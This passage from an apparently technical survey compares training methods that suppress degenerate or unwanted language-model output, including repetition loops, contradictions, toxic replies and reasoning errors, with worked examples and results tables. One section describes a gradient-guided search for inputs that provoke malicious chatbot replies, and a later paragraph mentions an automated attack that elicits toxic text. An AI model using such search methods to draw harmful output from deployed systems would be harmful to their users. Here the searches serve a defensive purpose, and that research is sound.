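Crowdworkers read a prefix with two continuations and chose the more natural one. They preferred the model with both kinds of unlikelihood training, using beam search, to the likelihood model in 41 of 50 comparisons. Its advantage was smaller over two decoding methods that reduce repetition without extra training. The crowdworkers preferred it in 47 of 80 comparisons with nucleus sampling and in 50 of 84 with beam blocking, which prevents the decoder from producing any 4-gram twice. Neither of the last two results is statistically significant.

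The researchers in the field who judged the same pairs did significantly prefer the unlikelihood model, choosing it in 30 of 36 comparisons with nucleus sampling and 25 of 34 with beam blocking. So the claim that it beats these decoding methods rests on 70 judgements by people who knew how language models go wrong. Samples this small also produce odd results. Human-written text beat the fully trained model 46 to 26, but only tied, 30 to 30, with the model that had skipped the token-level stage.

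### When two candidates compete

The token-level loss can raise a word it is supposed to suppress, because the unlikelihood loss on one candidate also raises the logits of the other candidates. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* adds up these effects to get the gradient on candidate i's logit:

p_i × (1 − Σ p_c / (1 − p_c)), with the sum over the other candidates c

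Suppose that after "We visited Rome, Paris and" the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6, "Rome" 0.3, and the true next word, "Berlin", 0.1. The gradient on the logit of "Rome" is 0.3 × (1 − 0.6/0.4), or −0.15, so a step of size one raises that logit by 0.15. The table compares this step with a step on the paper's own loss.

| Word | Before | Unlikelihood: logit | Unlikelihood: after | Contrast: logit | Contrast: after |
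|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (negative) | 0.600 | −0.34 | 0.475 | −0.60 | 0.413 |
| Rome (negative) | 0.300 | +0.15 | 0.389 | −0.30 | 0.279 |
| Berlin (true) | 0.100 | +0.19 | 0.135 | +0.90 | 0.308 |

Welleck and colleagues cover the case of several candidates in an appendix, where they rewrite the loss as an average of single-candidate losses, each with a larger α. The algebra is correct, but this form makes it hard to see that the candidates interact, with each loss pushing the other candidates up.

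The flaw has a limited effect. Likelihood training lowers the logit of "Rome" by 0.30 in the same step, so with α = 1 the logit still falls by 0.15 overall. It would rise only if "Paris" had a probability above two thirds, which is probably uncommon for a wrong word in human text. Once the probability of "Paris" drops below 0.5, the unlikelihood loss also starts to lower the logit of "Rome". Sequence-level training avoids the problem because it has only one candidate per position.

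The contrastive token loss, log(1 + Σ exp(z_neg − z_pos)), extends the pairwise contrast to several negative candidates and always lowers all their scores. The negatives are the previous 60 tokens instead of the whole context, and a token that occurs three times among them counts three times. Training adds this loss to the likelihood loss with equal weight.

After 50,000 steps of fine-tuning the smallest GPT-2 on Wikitext-103, greedy decoding repeated 50.9% of 4-grams with likelihood alone, 33.9% with token-level unlikelihood, 14.4% with both unlikelihood stages, and 0.8% with the contrastive loss. Human text repeated 1.1%. Part of the gap between unlikelihood and the contrastive loss comes from the training settings. Unlikelihood needed a tenth of the normal learning rate, because at the normal rate the model produced strings such as "blind blind blind" and runs of "chin" in the middle of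 otherwise normal articles. The contrastive loss remained stable at a rate a hundred times higher than the one unlikelihood needed.

The contrastive loss also raised perplexity far more on short passages than on the 512-token passages used for the main figure. Perplexity rose from 18.01 to 18.72 on 512-token passages, but from 25.95 to 64.01 on 50-token passages, where unlikelihood reached only 27.41. The contrastive paper attributes the jump to a mismatch between the lengths of the training and test passages. But it applied the contrastive loss to 150-token passages, so a 512-token average may mostly measure positions that the loss was not applied to. The generated text can also be incoherent. One sample about a man who married around 752 goes on to mention the Norman invasion and a building permit from Henry VIII.

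In human comparisons that left out highly repetitive texts, judges preferred the contrastive model to unlikelihood by 48% to 43%, but preferred unlikelihood on coherence by 45% to 39%. Neither difference was significant. The two methods are therefore about equally good on texts that don't loop, and the contrastive model's advantage is that it loops less often.

### Using repetition as a reward

Unlikelihood training requires choosing which tokens to penalize. In *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021) replaced that choice with a score for the whole continuation. They had GPT-2 continue a batch of prefixes greedily and gave each continuation a reward of one minus its share of repeated 4-grams. The training update multiplies each continuation's log-probability by its reward minus the batch's average reward.

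If a continuation with 30% repetition gets a reward of 0.7 and the batch average is 0.9, its weight is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, and the update lowers the probability of every token in it. A cleaner continuation with a reward of 1.0 has a weight of +0.1 and becomes more likely. The update on the repetitive text is gradient ascent with a small multiplier. This is less dangerous than gradient ascent on a fixed text because the model has to generate a continuation before the update can penalise it, so the penalty stops once greedy decoding no longer produces the loop.

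Lagutin and colleagues alternated these updates with likelihood and sequence-level unlikelihood updates. On the small GPT-2, repetition under greedy decoding fell from 5.5% with unlikelihood alone to under 1% with the best settings, at about the same perplexity. On the medium model, it fell from 2.4% to between 1.1% and 1.3%. There was no difference with nucleus sampling at 0.9. Using PPO, a more elaborate reinforcement learning algorithm, made perplexity unstable, and rewarding each token separately worked worse than giving one reward for the whole text.

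### Why loops sustain themselves

None of these methods explains why a model that has repeated a sentence once keeps repeating it. Xu and colleagues studied this by feeding a model the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and measuring the probability it gave each word in each copy. After a single earlier copy, more than 90% of the words had become more probable, even in sentences made of random words. With further copies, the probabilities almost always kept rising until they levelled off. They rose fastest for sentences that were probable to begin with, which are the sentences that greedy decoding produces. Human writers rarely repeat themselves this way, and only 0.02% of the sentences in Wikitext-103 repeat the one before.

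Their training method, DITTO, uses the same artificial loops. It repeats a sentence from the training text until the input is full, then trains the model so that each word's probability in one copy is a fixed fraction λ of its probability in the previous copy. The loss is −log(1 − |p_now − λ p_before|), with p_before held constant. If λ is 0.5 and "oranges" had a probability of 0.4 in the first copy, the target is 0.2 in the second. If the model gives it less than 0.2, the loss pushes it back up. Unlikelihood training has no such target and always pushes the probability towards zero. Half of DITTO's updates use this loss and half are ordinary likelihood updates.

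Xu and colleagues compared the methods on Wikitext-103 with greedy decoding. They measured quality with MAUVE, which scores from 0 to 1 how closely a set of generated texts resembles human texts.

| Training | Repeated 4-grams | Repeated sentences | Perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 44.2% | 14.5% | 25.68 | 0.34 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 7.4% | 26.98 | 0.57 |
| Token-level, then sequence-level | 7.6% | 0.05% | 25.95 | 0.48 |
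| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.85% | 24.33 | 0.77 |

DITTO leaves almost three times as much 4-gram repetition as the combined unlikelihood training, but human judges preferred DITTO's text in 65% of comparisons. According to Xu and colleagues, the unlikelihood model's continuations usually had little to do with the prefix. A low repetition score therefore doesn't prove that text is good, which matters when judging methods evaluated on little else. When Xu and colleagues reran their sentence test on the trained models, the probabilities still rose with each copy under unlikelihood but fell quickly under DITTO. Unlikelihood training apparently makes loops less likely to start but doesn't remove the mechanism that sustains them.

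In *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, Guan and Huang (2023) examined whether repetition comes from the order in which models learn. They trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on 1,000 passages and tracked its predictions. Early in training, the top prediction was a word from the context at about 90% of positions, and the model learned to predict new words only later. The loss on held-out text reached its lowest point while the model was still predicting too many repeats, so stopping there, as is usual, produces a repetitive model. Training longer reduced repetition but made the text incoherent because the model overfitted.

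The training data also affects repetition. Guan and Huang trained three models on Wikipedia text arranged in different ways and counted how many greedy continuations ended in a loop. The share was 60% for the model trained on ordinary passages, 96% for the one trained on passages of random unrelated sentences, and below 2% for the one trained on random sentences chosen so that neighbouring ones shared almost no words.

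Their remedy trains a model against an early copy of itself, with no loss term that directly penalises a chosen word. They fine-tune GPT-2 for one epoch, freeze a copy, and continue training. Wherever the frozen copy's top prediction is a repeat and the true next word is new, they add four times the frozen copy's logits to the model's own before computing the likelihood loss. Suppose the model and the frozen copy, which start out identical, both score the repeated word one unit above the right one. The sum then favours the repeat by five units, one from the model and four from the frozen copy. For the right word to win, the model must learn to score it more than four units above the repeat. They drop the frozen copy at generation time, and the model keeps its learned preference for the right word.

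On Wikitext-103, Guan and Huang's method raised the share of distinct 4-grams in greedy text from 24% to 58%, compared with 32% for token-level unlikelihood and 84% for human text. Loops still occurred, and Guan and Huang did not compare their method with sequence-level methods or use human judges.

### Loops in reasoning models

Larger models and better training data made repetition much rarer in ordinary chat models, but it returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, ran open reasoning models on competition maths problems and counted a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of its responses, and a 32-billion-parameter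 version in 37%. Another small model looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for the larger model whose outputs it was trained on.

Their explanation starts with likelihood training on data that takes the correct next step 70% of the time and goes back to the start 30% of the time. If the model can't tell the correct step from four others, it learns to spread the 70% over all five, at 14% each, while going back keeps its 30%, so greedy decoding goes back every time. A small Transformer they trained on an artificial path-finding task behaved this way. A penalty on repeats would take probability away from going back, but the model still wouldn't know which of the five steps is right.

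Raising the temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax, spreads probability more evenly and reduces looping, so many developers recommend a fairly high temperature. But in the artificial task, the model at temperature 1 still needed 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. In a variant of the task, Pipis and colleagues changed the training data to favour paths not yet tried. This eliminated looping under greedy decoding and raised accuracy from 44% to 100%, using likelihood training without any objective that lowers the probability of unwanted text.

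Loops are much more common on some tasks than others. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 700 problems likely to cause loops, such as long division to many digits and logical paradoxes. Open reasoning models looped on 15% to 62% of these problems. Models available through an online interface, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, looped on about 5% to 23%. On a standard set of competition maths problems, only one of the interface models ever looped. Some loops were cycles of digits, which occurred in every kind of model and persisted even at temperature 1. Others were repeated statements, which were common almost only in reasoning models.

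### Training or decoding

Developers can now reduce a model's repetition through its training data and rewards, but people who run a downloaded model mostly rely on decoding methods. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) lists unlikelihood training among the alternatives that need training access, which those users usually don't have.

Nucleus sampling, a decoding fix that helps a model avoid loops, can also trap it in one. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) derives this limit from the self-reinforcement effect. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 discards every alternative once a single token has a probability of 0.9 or more. A few repetitions are often enough to push the next token of a loop above that level, and then the decoder can't leave the loop. In 11 open models with up to 9 billion parameters, between 71% and 100% of the test phrases were in this state after 200 repetitions, compared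 with none under plain sampling.

A common remedy, the presence penalty, subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of every token already used. Subtracting 1, 2 or 3 only raises the trapping threshold from 0.9 to 0.961, 0.985 or 0.9945, and the model's confidence in a long loop can exceed all of these. A bounded penalty protects the model during training, but a penalty applied during sampling has to outgrow the model's confidence in the loop. DRY, the sampler described in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, increases its penalty exponentially with the length of the repeated passage. By default it doesn't count matches across line breaks, colons, quotation marks or asterisks, so it can miss loops in structured text such as lists and data records. Chen and Wang found that it also lowered accuracy on two maths benchmarks by 2.5 to 14.2 points. Their method bases the penalty on how often the same continuation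 has occurred instead of the length of the match. It kept the accuracy of ordinary sampling, and only one of 1,800 structured outputs ran on to the length limit.

Less targeted penalties do more harm. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports that, with a repetition penalty of 1.30, one model ran to the maximum length with increasingly broken syntax in 22 of 30 attempts at a Rust program. A penalty of 1.15 did not affect the code. Programs have to reuse the same names and symbols constantly, so penalizing every reused token makes correct code less likely.

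Training-time penalties for repetition are now usually part of the reward, an approach much like Lagutin and colleagues' method. *OmniVL-Guard* (2026), which trains a model to detect forged images and text, subtracts the share of repeated 3-grams from the reward. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) applies an n-gram penalty only when repetition exceeds a threshold, so the model can still repeat itself as normal reasoning requires. In *One Byte, One Token* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model reads and writes single bytes, of which there are only 256. Presence and frequency penalties had no effect on its loops, because every common byte appears within a few steps and the penalties then lower all their probabilities together. The developers instead used DPO and fine-tuning on the model's own outputs, with a loop detector that stops generation as a last resort.

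Counting n-grams can't catch every loop. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* distinguishes verbatim loops from "doom looping", where a model rephrases the same doubt for thousands of tokens without settling it. Such text can score low on 4-gram repetition. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* partly addresses this by also penalising sentences that are too close in meaning to earlier ones.

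## Suppressing replies that people have marked as bad

A program can find repetition by counting n-grams, but it can't find insults or contradictions that way. People have to mark examples of what a model should not say, or train a classifier to mark them. The mark usually applies to a whole reply, although often only one or two words make the reply bad. Methods for suppressing bad replies differ mainly in how they avoid lowering the probability of the other tokens.

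### Pushing only while a reply is still likely

He and Glass used plain gradient ascent on malicious replies. They kept the model from degrading by mixing in ordinary training and by stopping early on each reply.

The search for an input that provokes a malicious reply starts from a random input and changes one word at a time. At each position it uses the gradient to shortlist 100 replacement words, tries them all, and keeps the one that makes the malicious reply most likely. It goes through the input up to five times and repeats the process from five different starting points. A stricter version requires the input to look like something a user might type. One such input mentioned Photoshop and Skype and ended "i ca n't buy it", and the malicious reply was "you have no money".

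The input counts as a hit if it makes the reply likely enough. On the Ubuntu dataset of technical-support chats, every word of the reply must be more probable than the average word in real replies. The model's perplexity on this dataset was 59.49, so the threshold is 1/59.49, or about 1.7%. Training alternates ascent and ordinary steps until the input is no longer a hit, then moves on to the next sentence. He and Glass went through the list 20 times, searching for new inputs each time.

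The stopping rule ends training once the unwanted text has become rare. A fading gradient serves the same purpose in other losses.

The table shows results for a training list of 500 malicious sentences and a test list of 500 others that the model never trained against.

| Dataset | Hits, training list | Hits, test list | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 16.4% → 0% | 12.6% → 2.0% | 59.49 → 60.42 |
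| Switchboard | 27.8% → 3.8% | 27.6% → 13.4% | 42.81 → 42.91 |
| OpenSubtitles | 40.7% → 5.8% | 36.6% → 12.2% | 70.81 → 77.90 |

The test sentences were mostly close relatives of the training sentences, such as "are you broken" for "you are broken", so the fall in test hits shows that the effect spreads to rewordings. Adding 2,000 machine-written paraphrases to the training list cut test hits further, to 0%, 2.6% and 6.0%. On Ubuntu this raised perplexity to 62.11. On OpenSubtitles perplexity was 77.90 with the original list, 68.77 with 500 paraphrases and 74.07 with 2,000, which suggests that much of the apparent increase in perplexity there is noise.

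A model with a hit rate of zero can still produce malicious replies. On Ubuntu, an input stops counting as a hit when any one word of the malicious reply has a probability below 1.7%. Suppose the reply is "i hate you" and ascent lowers "hate" to 1.6%, while "i", "you" and the end-of-sentence marker each have a probability of 50%. The input is no longer a hit, but the model would still give this reply about once in 500 samples. The measure can also be too strict. If all four tokens are just above the threshold, the input is a hit, although the model would give the reply only about once in 12 million samples.

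The exemption He and Glass made for the end marker and six common words protects only the most frequent words. Their list included the sentence "no one will help you", in which only "you" was exempt. The penalty therefore also fell on "help", a word that a technical-support model has to use very often.

He and Glass used a similar method against dull replies, which are bad only because the model overuses them. On Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, the model's most common reply made up 37.4% of its greedy output, while the most common human reply made up 10.0%. They tracked how often each reply had occurred in the last 200 batches and applied ascent to any reply above a chosen frequency. With a limit of 1%, the share of the model's most common reply fell to 9.8%, and perplexity rose from 42.81 to 44.32.

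The end marker appears in every penalised reply, so training lowered its probability every time. The model then had trouble stopping and began to write long, ungrammatical replies. Removing the negative gradient from the marker made replies extremely short, presumably because lowering the probability of the other words raises the marker's probability at their positions. He and Glass settled on scaling the marker's negative gradient by 0.1.

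Human judges compared 300 replies per dataset from before and after this training. They preferred the new replies by 36.4% to 18.3% on Switchboard, 21.3% to 14.0% on Ubuntu and 22.6% to 19.0% on OpenSubtitles, and called the rest ties. He and Glass call all three margins significant, but the one on OpenSubtitles is only about 68 judgements to 57, which could easily be chance. They also note that the more varied replies were sometimes unrelated to the input.

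### Contradictions, copying and overused words

*Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) replaced gradient ascent with the unlikelihood loss and applied it to several faults of dialogue models, starting from a model pretrained on about 2.2 billion Reddit examples.

The experiments on contradictions used a dataset of sentence pairs from conversations, in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or is neutral. Some of the consistent pairs came from the same conversation. Others, called triple-entailing, were consistent only according to labels that crowdworkers had attached to each sentence, so they are noisier. The model trained with the likelihood loss on consistent and neutral pairs, and with the unlikelihood loss on every token of the contradicting replies.

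| Reply | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Preferred to a contradiction, before | Preferred to a contradiction, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, same conversation | 8.5 | 9.1 | 72% | 96% |
| Consistent by labels only | 17.5 | 26.6 | 41% | 85% |
| Neutral | 36.7 | 39.4 | 18% | 78% |
| Contradicting | 12.5 | 248.9 | – | – |

"Preferred" means the model gave the reply a lower perplexity than it gave a contradicting one. Before the training, contradictions were more probable on average than neutral replies, which Li and colleagues attributed to the words that contradictions share with the sentence they contradict. After the training, contradictions were far less probable, while perplexity on ordinary conversation rose only from 11.4 to 11.9.

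The penalty made the same sentence likely or unlikely depending on what came before it, rather than simply making certain words rare. In one example, the first speaker says that they love watching baseball and basketball but don't like running. Training raised the perplexity of "I love running" as the next line from 25.5 to 226.9, and lowered that of "I despise running" from 29.9 to 9.4. When the first speaker does like running, the perplexity after training is 3.1 for "I love running" and 247.1 for "I despise running".

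The training data probably kept the unlikelihood loss from suppressing harmless words here. "I", "love" and "running" occur in both consistent and contradicting replies, so the likelihood loss raises their probability about as often as the unlikelihood loss lowers it. The two effects cancel except where a word's probability depends on the earlier sentence, so the model learns that dependence. This works only if the good examples use much the same vocabulary as the bad ones. He and Glass took their ordinary updates from technical-support chats, telephone calls and film subtitles, whose vocabulary did not match that of their malicious list.

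The protection was incomplete, since the consistent replies with the noisier labels also became less probable, with their perplexity rising from 17.5 to 26.6. The effect was also weaker in full conversations, where a reply may contradict a line from several turns earlier. There the perplexity of contradictions rose from 35.9 to 63.5, and the model preferred neutral replies to contradictions 69.8% of the time, up from 36.8%. In this experiment, Li and colleagues measured only the probabilities of prepared replies, not how often the model contradicted itself in its own replies.

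To reduce copying, training penalised each token in the model's own replies that belonged to an n-gram already present in the conversation. On ConvAI2, a set of conversations between people playing assigned characters, the share of copied n-grams fell from 11.3% to 3.3%, close to the human 2.2%, and perplexity rose from 11.4 to 11.8. Some copying is useful on Wizard of Wikipedia, where the model receives passages to draw on. Copying there fell from 44.1% to 22.9%, against 16.0% for humans, but F1, which measures word overlap with a human reply, fell from 0.368 to 0.346, and repetition within replies rose from 1.4% to 3.7%.

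Overused words are the case in which every penalised token is innocent. No single use of "really" is wrong, and the fault is only that the model uses it too often. Li and colleagues counted how often each word appeared in the model's output over the last 256 batches and compared the share with the human one. The penalty on a word is the unlikelihood loss multiplied by:

β = p_model × log(p_model / p_human)

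A word gets no penalty unless the model uses it more often than people do. If a word makes up 4% of the model's output and 2% of human text, β is 0.04 × 0.69, or about 0.028. β is this small for every word, which is why the overall strength α had to be as high as 1,000 to have its full effect.

| Training | Perplexity | F1 | Share of frequent words | Share of the rarest words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
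| Human text | – | – | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| Likelihood | 11.4 | 0.199 | 49.1% | 6.8% |
| α = 1 | 11.4 | 0.200 | 48.3% | 6.3% |
| α = 10 | 11.9 | 0.201 | 45.9% | 5.8% |
| α = 100 | 12.5 | 0.190 | 43.0% | 7.1% |
| α = 1,000 | 14.4 | 0.174 | 39.9% | 7.3% |

The strongest penalty reduced the share of frequent words to the human level, but it raised perplexity by three points and lowered F1. Most of the freed probability went to words of medium frequency, as the gradient of the unlikelihood loss predicts, and the model then used these words more often than people do. Very little went to the rarest words. In human comparisons of whole conversations, judges significantly preferred the models with α of 10 and 100 to the likelihood model, but not those with α of 1 or 1,000.

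### Choosing what should replace the bad token

The contrastive token loss used against repetition needs the correct next word, and nobody supplies a correct word for each position of an insult. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, take the replacement from the model itself. CRINGE stands for "ContRastive Iterative Negative GEneration". Good replies train with the likelihood loss as usual, and each token of a bad reply goes through the following steps:

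1. Compute the model's scores for the next token.
2. Take the k highest-scoring tokens, leaving out the bad one.
3. Draw one of these at random, according to their probabilities.
4. Apply the pairwise contrast, with the drawn token as the wanted one.

Suppose the user writes "I failed my exam" and the marked reply is "You are so stupid". After "You are so", the model gives "close" a probability of 0.35, "stupid" 0.30, "unlucky" 0.20 and "dumb" 0.15. If the sampled word is "close", the push is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.35), or 0.46. A step of size one on the logits lowers the probability of "stupid" to 0.17 and raises that of "close" to 0.51.

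In about one draw in five, however, the loss contrasts "stupid" with "dumb". The push is then 0.67, and the step lowers the probability of "stupid" to 0.15 but raises that of "dumb" from 0.15 to 0.29. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the model is good enough to offer reasonable candidates.

CRINGE does not identify which word made the reply bad either. If "You" has a probability of 0.5 at the start of the reply and CRINGE samples "I", with a probability of 0.4, as the alternative, the gradient pushing down the score of "You" is 0.56, slightly more than the 0.5 from the unlikelihood loss. The advantage is that CRINGE shifts probability to one plausible alternative at a time, while tokens outside the top k get no direct push.

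The iterative part of the method can correct bad draws. After training, the model writes new replies to the original training prompts. A classifier trained on the original good and bad examples labels each new reply, and the labeled replies are added to the training set for another round. If the first round taught the model to write "You are so dumb", the classifier should mark that reply as bad, and the second round will lower its probability. Adolphs and colleagues found that two rounds were enough for a clear improvement.

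They tested the method on three tasks. In the first, a model with 400 million parameters replied to toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions, and a classifier labeled each reply as safe or unsafe. In the second, another classifier flagged replies that contradicted the conversation. In the third, a larger model learned from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks people gave in open conversations, and its replies were scored by F1 against human replies.

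| Training | Safe replies | Replies without contradiction | F1, conversations with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 59.4% | 79.3% | 14.9 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 92.3% | 17.5 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 95.3% | 17.8 |
| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9% | 96.5% | 17.8 |

The classifier judged replies that the models wrote themselves, which Li and colleagues had not tested. Unlikelihood training reduced the share of contradicting replies from about 21% to 8%.

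The fairest comparison between the two losses uses one round of CRINGE, because relabelling could also be added to unlikelihood training. After one round, CRINGE scores eight points higher than unlikelihood training on safety, three points higher on contradictions and almost the same on general feedback. The repeated version's 99.9% is also less reliable, because the classifier that produced the score had also labelled the new replies for the second round of safety training. Adolphs and colleagues also tested the models with Google's Perspective API, a separate toxicity detector, and report that the results confirmed CRINGE's advantage.

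Neither loss made ordinary conversation worse as measured by F1 on ConvAI2, where the safety models scored between 15.9 and 16.6. That test doesn't measure the quality of the safe replies to toxic messages. In the three samples that Adolphs and colleagues print, the CRINGE model opens every reply with "I'm sorry", and one reply then asks whether the user has any pets. On the feedback task, the second round lowered F1 from 18.4 to 17.8 on topics absent from training, possibly because of overfitting.

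### Penalising bad sentences during pretraining

He and Glass, Li and colleagues, and Adolphs and colleagues all corrected models that were already trained. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a penalty works better when applied from the start of training. Korbak, Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2-sized models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens, and scored each piece of the training text automatically. A classifier rated each sentence for toxicity, a detector looked for names, phone numbers and other personal information, and a program checked each line of Python code against the official style guide. In the unlikelihood version, the model trained with the likelihood loss on pieces that scored above a threshold, and with the unlikelihood loss on every token of pieces that scored below it.

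The outcome depended heavily on the task. On toxicity, unlikelihood training substantially reduced the toxic content of the model's output. It also made the model far more resistant than any other method did to an attack in which another language model wrote prompts to draw out toxic text, building on the most successful ones over ten rounds. But the model's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, was very low.

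The pattern reversed for personal information. Unlikelihood matched ordinary pretraining on LAMBADA accuracy but reduced leaks only slightly, and it was the only method that did not make the model more robust to attack than ordinary pretraining. On code, it reduced style violations only slightly and still got the lowest scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

The penalty on innocent tokens probably explains the damage. A toxic sentence consists mostly of words that the model needs everywhere, and a model that is still learning the language has little established knowledge to withstand the penalty. The same problem may explain the failure on personal information. The penalty is strongest on probable tokens, and in "call me on" followed by a phone number, the words are fairly predictable but the digits are not, so most of the penalty falls on the words. However, Korbak and colleagues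 tuned the penalty's strength separately for each task, so part of the difference may come from the settings.

Conditional training, the best overall method in their comparison, puts a marker before each sentence to record whether the scorer rated it good or bad, then trains on everything with the likelihood loss, without penalising any token. At generation time, the text starts with the marker for good. This lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011, with capabilities close to those of ordinary pretraining. The model learns grammar and facts from the bad sentences without becoming more likely to write them after the good marker. It can still write them, so the protection depends on who controls the marker.

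Conditional training also worked better when it began early. On personal information, a model trained this way throughout scored 0.0013 (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 for a model that spent the first half of its training on the likelihood loss alone.

### Wrong steps in reasoning

By 2026, researchers were applying the same idea to mathematical reasoning. Bad answers are easy to mark here because a program can check the final result, but a wrong solution may contain hundreds of correct steps and one mistake. Liu and colleagues' method, RIFT, penalises a wrong answer in proportion to its probability. It treats each solution as a single unit, which they name as a limitation.

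Each model wrote eight solutions to each of 3,000 competition-style problems. Correct solutions got a reward of 1 and the ordinary likelihood loss, while wrong ones got a reward of −0.2 and the linear penalty. The main comparison was with rejection sampling fine-tuning, which trains on the correct solutions and discards the wrong ones. The table shows average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks.

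| Model | Before | Correct solutions only | DPO | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion parameters | 22.5% | 25.6% | 31.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 29.0% | 45.8% | 40.7% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 29.5% | 42.4% | 41.6% | 44.3% |

RIFT improves on training with correct solutions alone by 11.4 points for the smallest model and two to three points for the other two. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the wrong solutions, but the experiment doesn't establish that. If the code follows the printed formula, the penalty on whole solutions is practically inactive, which leaves RIFT training on the correct solutions, as the comparison method does. The two runs also used different software, and the comparison method's learning rate was five times as high, so RIFT's lower learning rate could explain some or all of its advantage. Running RIFT without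 the wrong solutions, and with everything else unchanged, would show whether they contribute to the improvement.

Negative Self-Distillation, the method of Pei and colleagues, tries to find the guilty tokens inside a solution. It needs no correct answers and no human marks. For each problem, training works as follows:

1. The model writes a solution.
2. The model reads the problem and its solution and writes an instruction that would lead a solver astray. The instruction describes a student with a particular bad habit, such as skipping the check that this solution depends on.
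3. A frozen copy of the model computes the probability of each token in the solution twice, once with the careless instruction and once without it.
4. The gate for each token is the first probability minus the second, or zero if the difference is negative.
5. The loss on each token is its gate multiplied by 1/(2 − p), where p is the current model's probability for that token.

The expression 1/(2 − p) is the unlikelihood loss after a sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. It rises from 0.5 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1, so the penalty on a token never exceeds its gate. The gradient on the token's logit is the gate times p(1 − p)/(2 − p)², which reaches its maximum of 0.125 times the gate when p is two thirds.

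The table gives invented numbers for three tokens in a solution at the start of training, when the current model is still identical to the frozen copy. The last column shows what the plain unlikelihood loss would do.

| Token | Probability, careless | Probability, plain | Gate | Push on the logit | Push from unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So", before a hasty conclusion | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.015 | 0.20 |
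| "=" | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.99 |
| "Wait", before a check | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

Unlikelihood training penalises the equals sign most. The gated loss barely penalises it and doesn't penalise "Wait", because a careless solver would be less likely to write "Wait". An extra term penalises the model for drifting from the frozen copy.

Pei and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks with thinking mode off. Average accuracy rose by 2.3 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 7.5 for the 4-billion model and 6.0 for the 8-billion model. They think the smallest model gained least because it writes poorer careless instructions. A related method, which trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that has seen the correct solution, raised accuracy by about one point or less at each size. With thinking mode on, the 4-billion model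 gained 3.0 points, and more than half of that came from a single benchmark.

The gate only partly solves the problem of innocent tokens. Pei and colleagues sorted tokens into style words and mathematical words, and found that the gate still gave style words 2.6 to 3.5 times as much weight on average, depending on the type of negative prompt. That ratio is better than the 5.4 they measured for imitating the informed copy, but the penalty still falls mainly on the wrong kind of word.

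One control experiment also makes it doubtful that the gain comes from avoiding careless reasoning. Pei and colleagues replaced the careless instruction with a random Wikipedia passage unrelated to the problem, and the method still performed competitively. Such a passage can't point to a specific flaw in the reasoning, although it may disturb the model enough to make some weak steps more likely. An instruction written from the problem alone, without the model's solution, gave an average gain of 7.3 points on four benchmarks, compared with 7.8 for the full method.

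Longer, more careful answers could also account for much of the improvement. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's use of words such as "Wait", which signal that it is checking its work, from 3.6 to 7.5 times per answer. Imitating the informed copy reduced the count to 2.2. The gate never penalises a token that the negative prompt makes less likely, so if both kinds of prompt discourage checking, the method will preserve these words while lowering the probability of competing tokens. This explanation would also fit the smaller gain in thinking mode, where the model already checks its work.

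Liu and colleagues and Pei and colleagues disagree about how strongly to penalize tokens the model is confident in. Liu and colleagues want a strong penalty, because they regard a high probability in a wrong solution as a sign that the model is confidently wrong. Pei and colleagues want almost none, because they expect most tokens with a probability above 0.9 to be harmless. Their losses nevertheless treat such tokens almost identically. For a single token with a probability of 0.99, the linear penalty pushes the logit down by 0.0099 and the capped penalty by 0.0097, before scaling by the reward or the gate. Both losses therefore have little effect on confident tokens, even when those tokens are mistakes.

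## Ranking whole outputs against each other

Most translations and summaries fall somewhere between good and bad. If a human version exists, an automatic metric can score and rank any number of a model's outputs for the same input. BLEU does this for translation and ROUGE for summarisation, both by counting the words and n-grams that an output shares with the human version.

Likelihood training doesn't teach a model to rank its own outputs well. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BRIO*, had BART, a pretrained summarisation model, write two summaries of each news article. BART gave the higher probability to the summary with the higher ROUGE score only 54.8% of the time. Beam search looks for the most probable output, so with poor ranking a wider search can give worse results. BART's score on ROUGE-1, which counts single words, fell from 44.29 with four beams to 42.79 with a hundred.

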